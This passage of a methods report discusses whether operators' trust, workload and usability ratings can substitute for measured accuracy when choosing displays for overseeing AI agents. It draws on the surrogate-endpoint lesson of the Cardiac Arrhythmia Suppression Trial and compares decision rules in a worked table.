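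Trust ratings are only weakly related to reliance, and a programmer's refusal to work without AI is stronger evidence of preference than a questionnaire score. Experimenters can measure preference through behaviour by letting operators choose their display for a final block of missions. However, people may frequently use a tool that doesn't help them. The programmers in the 2025 trial could decline to use AI on any task where it was allowed, but they were still slower on average when they had the option.

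The simplest argument for giving ratings weight is that operators' experience matters in itself. People who use a display eight hours a day have an interest in whether it frustrates them, even if the frustration never causes a mission to fail. An employer can reasonably accept slightly slower decisions in return for a less exhausting job. This argument holds whether or not ratings are linked to performance, but it requires a questionnaire that covers what operators care about, and ratings from professionals who will use the display for years rather than from students who use it for an hour.

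METR also argues that surveys are practical because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work, and can address questions that an experiment can't. It recommends using them to complement experiments, and suggests prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over individual workers as respondents.

### When a rating can stand in for performance

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. For example, a trial that is too short for many strokes to occur can measure blood pressure instead.

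A plausible surrogate measure can lead to harmful decisions. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo. Two of them, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as those on the placebo. The correlation between irregular beats and death was real, but it did not predict the effect of suppressing the beats with these drugs.

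In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. A surrogate must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome should not depend on which treatment they received. A usability score could stand in for accuracy only if operators who gave the same score were equally accurate whichever display they used.

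A rating can pass this test in one experiment and still be a poor surrogate for performance. In the invented mediation example, where operators learned from a new display how the agent made mistakes, trust predicted accuracy and accounted for the display's whole effect. But a friendlier voice would have raised trust without improving any decisions. Statisticians therefore also check across many trials whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most.

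Suppose 12 earlier experiments on similar displays showed that accuracy usually rises by about half as much as usability, both measured in standard deviations, and that predictions for a new display are uncertain by ±0.2. If a new display raises usability by 0.3, the predicted accuracy gain is 0.15, with a range from −0.05 to 0.35, so the experimenters still can't tell whether the display improves accuracy. They could predict an improvement with some confidence only if usability rose by more than 0.4.

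The vehicle experiments are far from sufficient for such a calculation. Only five of the pooled experiments have separate ratings for each display, and all five varied transparency in the same task. Ratings might help predict sensitivity, which generally improved along with them, but the experiments give no reason to expect the same for correct rejections, which did not improve. A team therefore can't use trust, workload or usability ratings as a substitute for measuring whether operators catch the agent's errors.

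Experimenters are most tempted to substitute ratings for task results when errors are rare. If an agent is wrong once in every 1,000 missions, a session of 50 missions has only about a 5% chance of including an error. But experimenters can insert errors deliberately, as nearly all the vehicle-task and convoy experiments did. Operators may be more alert in an experiment than in service, so the results probably overstate their performance, but they are still much closer to the outcome of interest than questionnaire ratings are.

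### Rules for choosing a display

Experimenters often have to recommend one display despite mixed results. Some average the outcomes into a single score. Suppose a new display does not change accuracy, but raises trust by 0.6 standard deviations and usability by 0.5. The average gain is (0 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.37, which looks like a moderate improvement even though decisions are no more accurate.

The gain in the total can also be statistically significant. Trust and usability are usually correlated, so suppose their correlation is .5 and neither correlates with accuracy. The average of the three scores then has a standard deviation of 0.67, so the gain of 0.37 is 0.55 standard deviations. An experiment with separate groups of about 53 operators each would have an 80% chance of finding a significant improvement in "overall effectiveness", even though the display does not improve decisions.

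In the table below, Display X is the display from this example, and Y and Z are two invented alternatives. Gains are in standard deviations relative to the current display.

| | Accuracy | Trust | Usability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display X | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Display Y | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Display Z | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.10 |

With equal weights, X wins. The experimenters could instead choose on performance and use ratings only to break ties. If they treat accuracy gains within 0.2 of each other as tied, there are no ties here, so Z wins. They could also choose on performance but set minimum requirements for the ratings. If usability must not fall by more than 0.5, Z is disqualified and Y wins.

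The total remains a poor basis for choosing a display even if the weights are changed. If trust and usability share the remaining weight equally, X wins until accuracy has about 56% of the weight, Y wins from there to about 65%, and Z wins above that. Few people could say whether accuracy deserves 55% or 60%, yet the choice between X and Y depends on it. Trust and usability ratings may also both reflect a general liking for the display, which the total would then count twice. Finally, a shorter session makes accuracy scores noisier, so the same gain in percentage points is smaller in standard deviations. Halving the number of missions therefore reduces the influence of accuracy even if its weight stays the same.

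A weighted total is defensible when the weights come from real costs. If a defence force can put a price on a wrong vehicle, a minute's delay and an operator who resigns, it can add them up. It would also need evidence that a lower workload score leads to fewer resignations.

Using ratings only to break ties in task performance is the best rule when operators have to use whatever display they get and errors have serious consequences. However, experimenters may declare a tie too easily. They need an equivalence test, because a non-significant difference in accuracy doesn't establish a tie. Workload and usability ratings can then break the tie, but trust ratings shouldn't, because higher trust is not an improvement by itself.

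For most experiments, the safest rule is to choose the design with the best task performance among those whose ratings meet minimum requirements. This avoids selecting a display that people like but that doesn't improve their decisions, or an accurate one that they can't bear to use. The requirements should be justified, for example by the workload at which performance dropped in longer pilot sessions or the usability score below which operators switched the system off. Because a noisy average can meet a requirement by chance, experimenters should require the whole confidence interval to meet it.

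A minimum for trust would penalise a display that shows operators how unreliable a poor agent is, so a minimum for the correct rejection rate makes more sense. In the vehicle task, the experimenters could require that high transparency lower this rate by no more than five percentage points, then choose the display with the higher overall accuracy.
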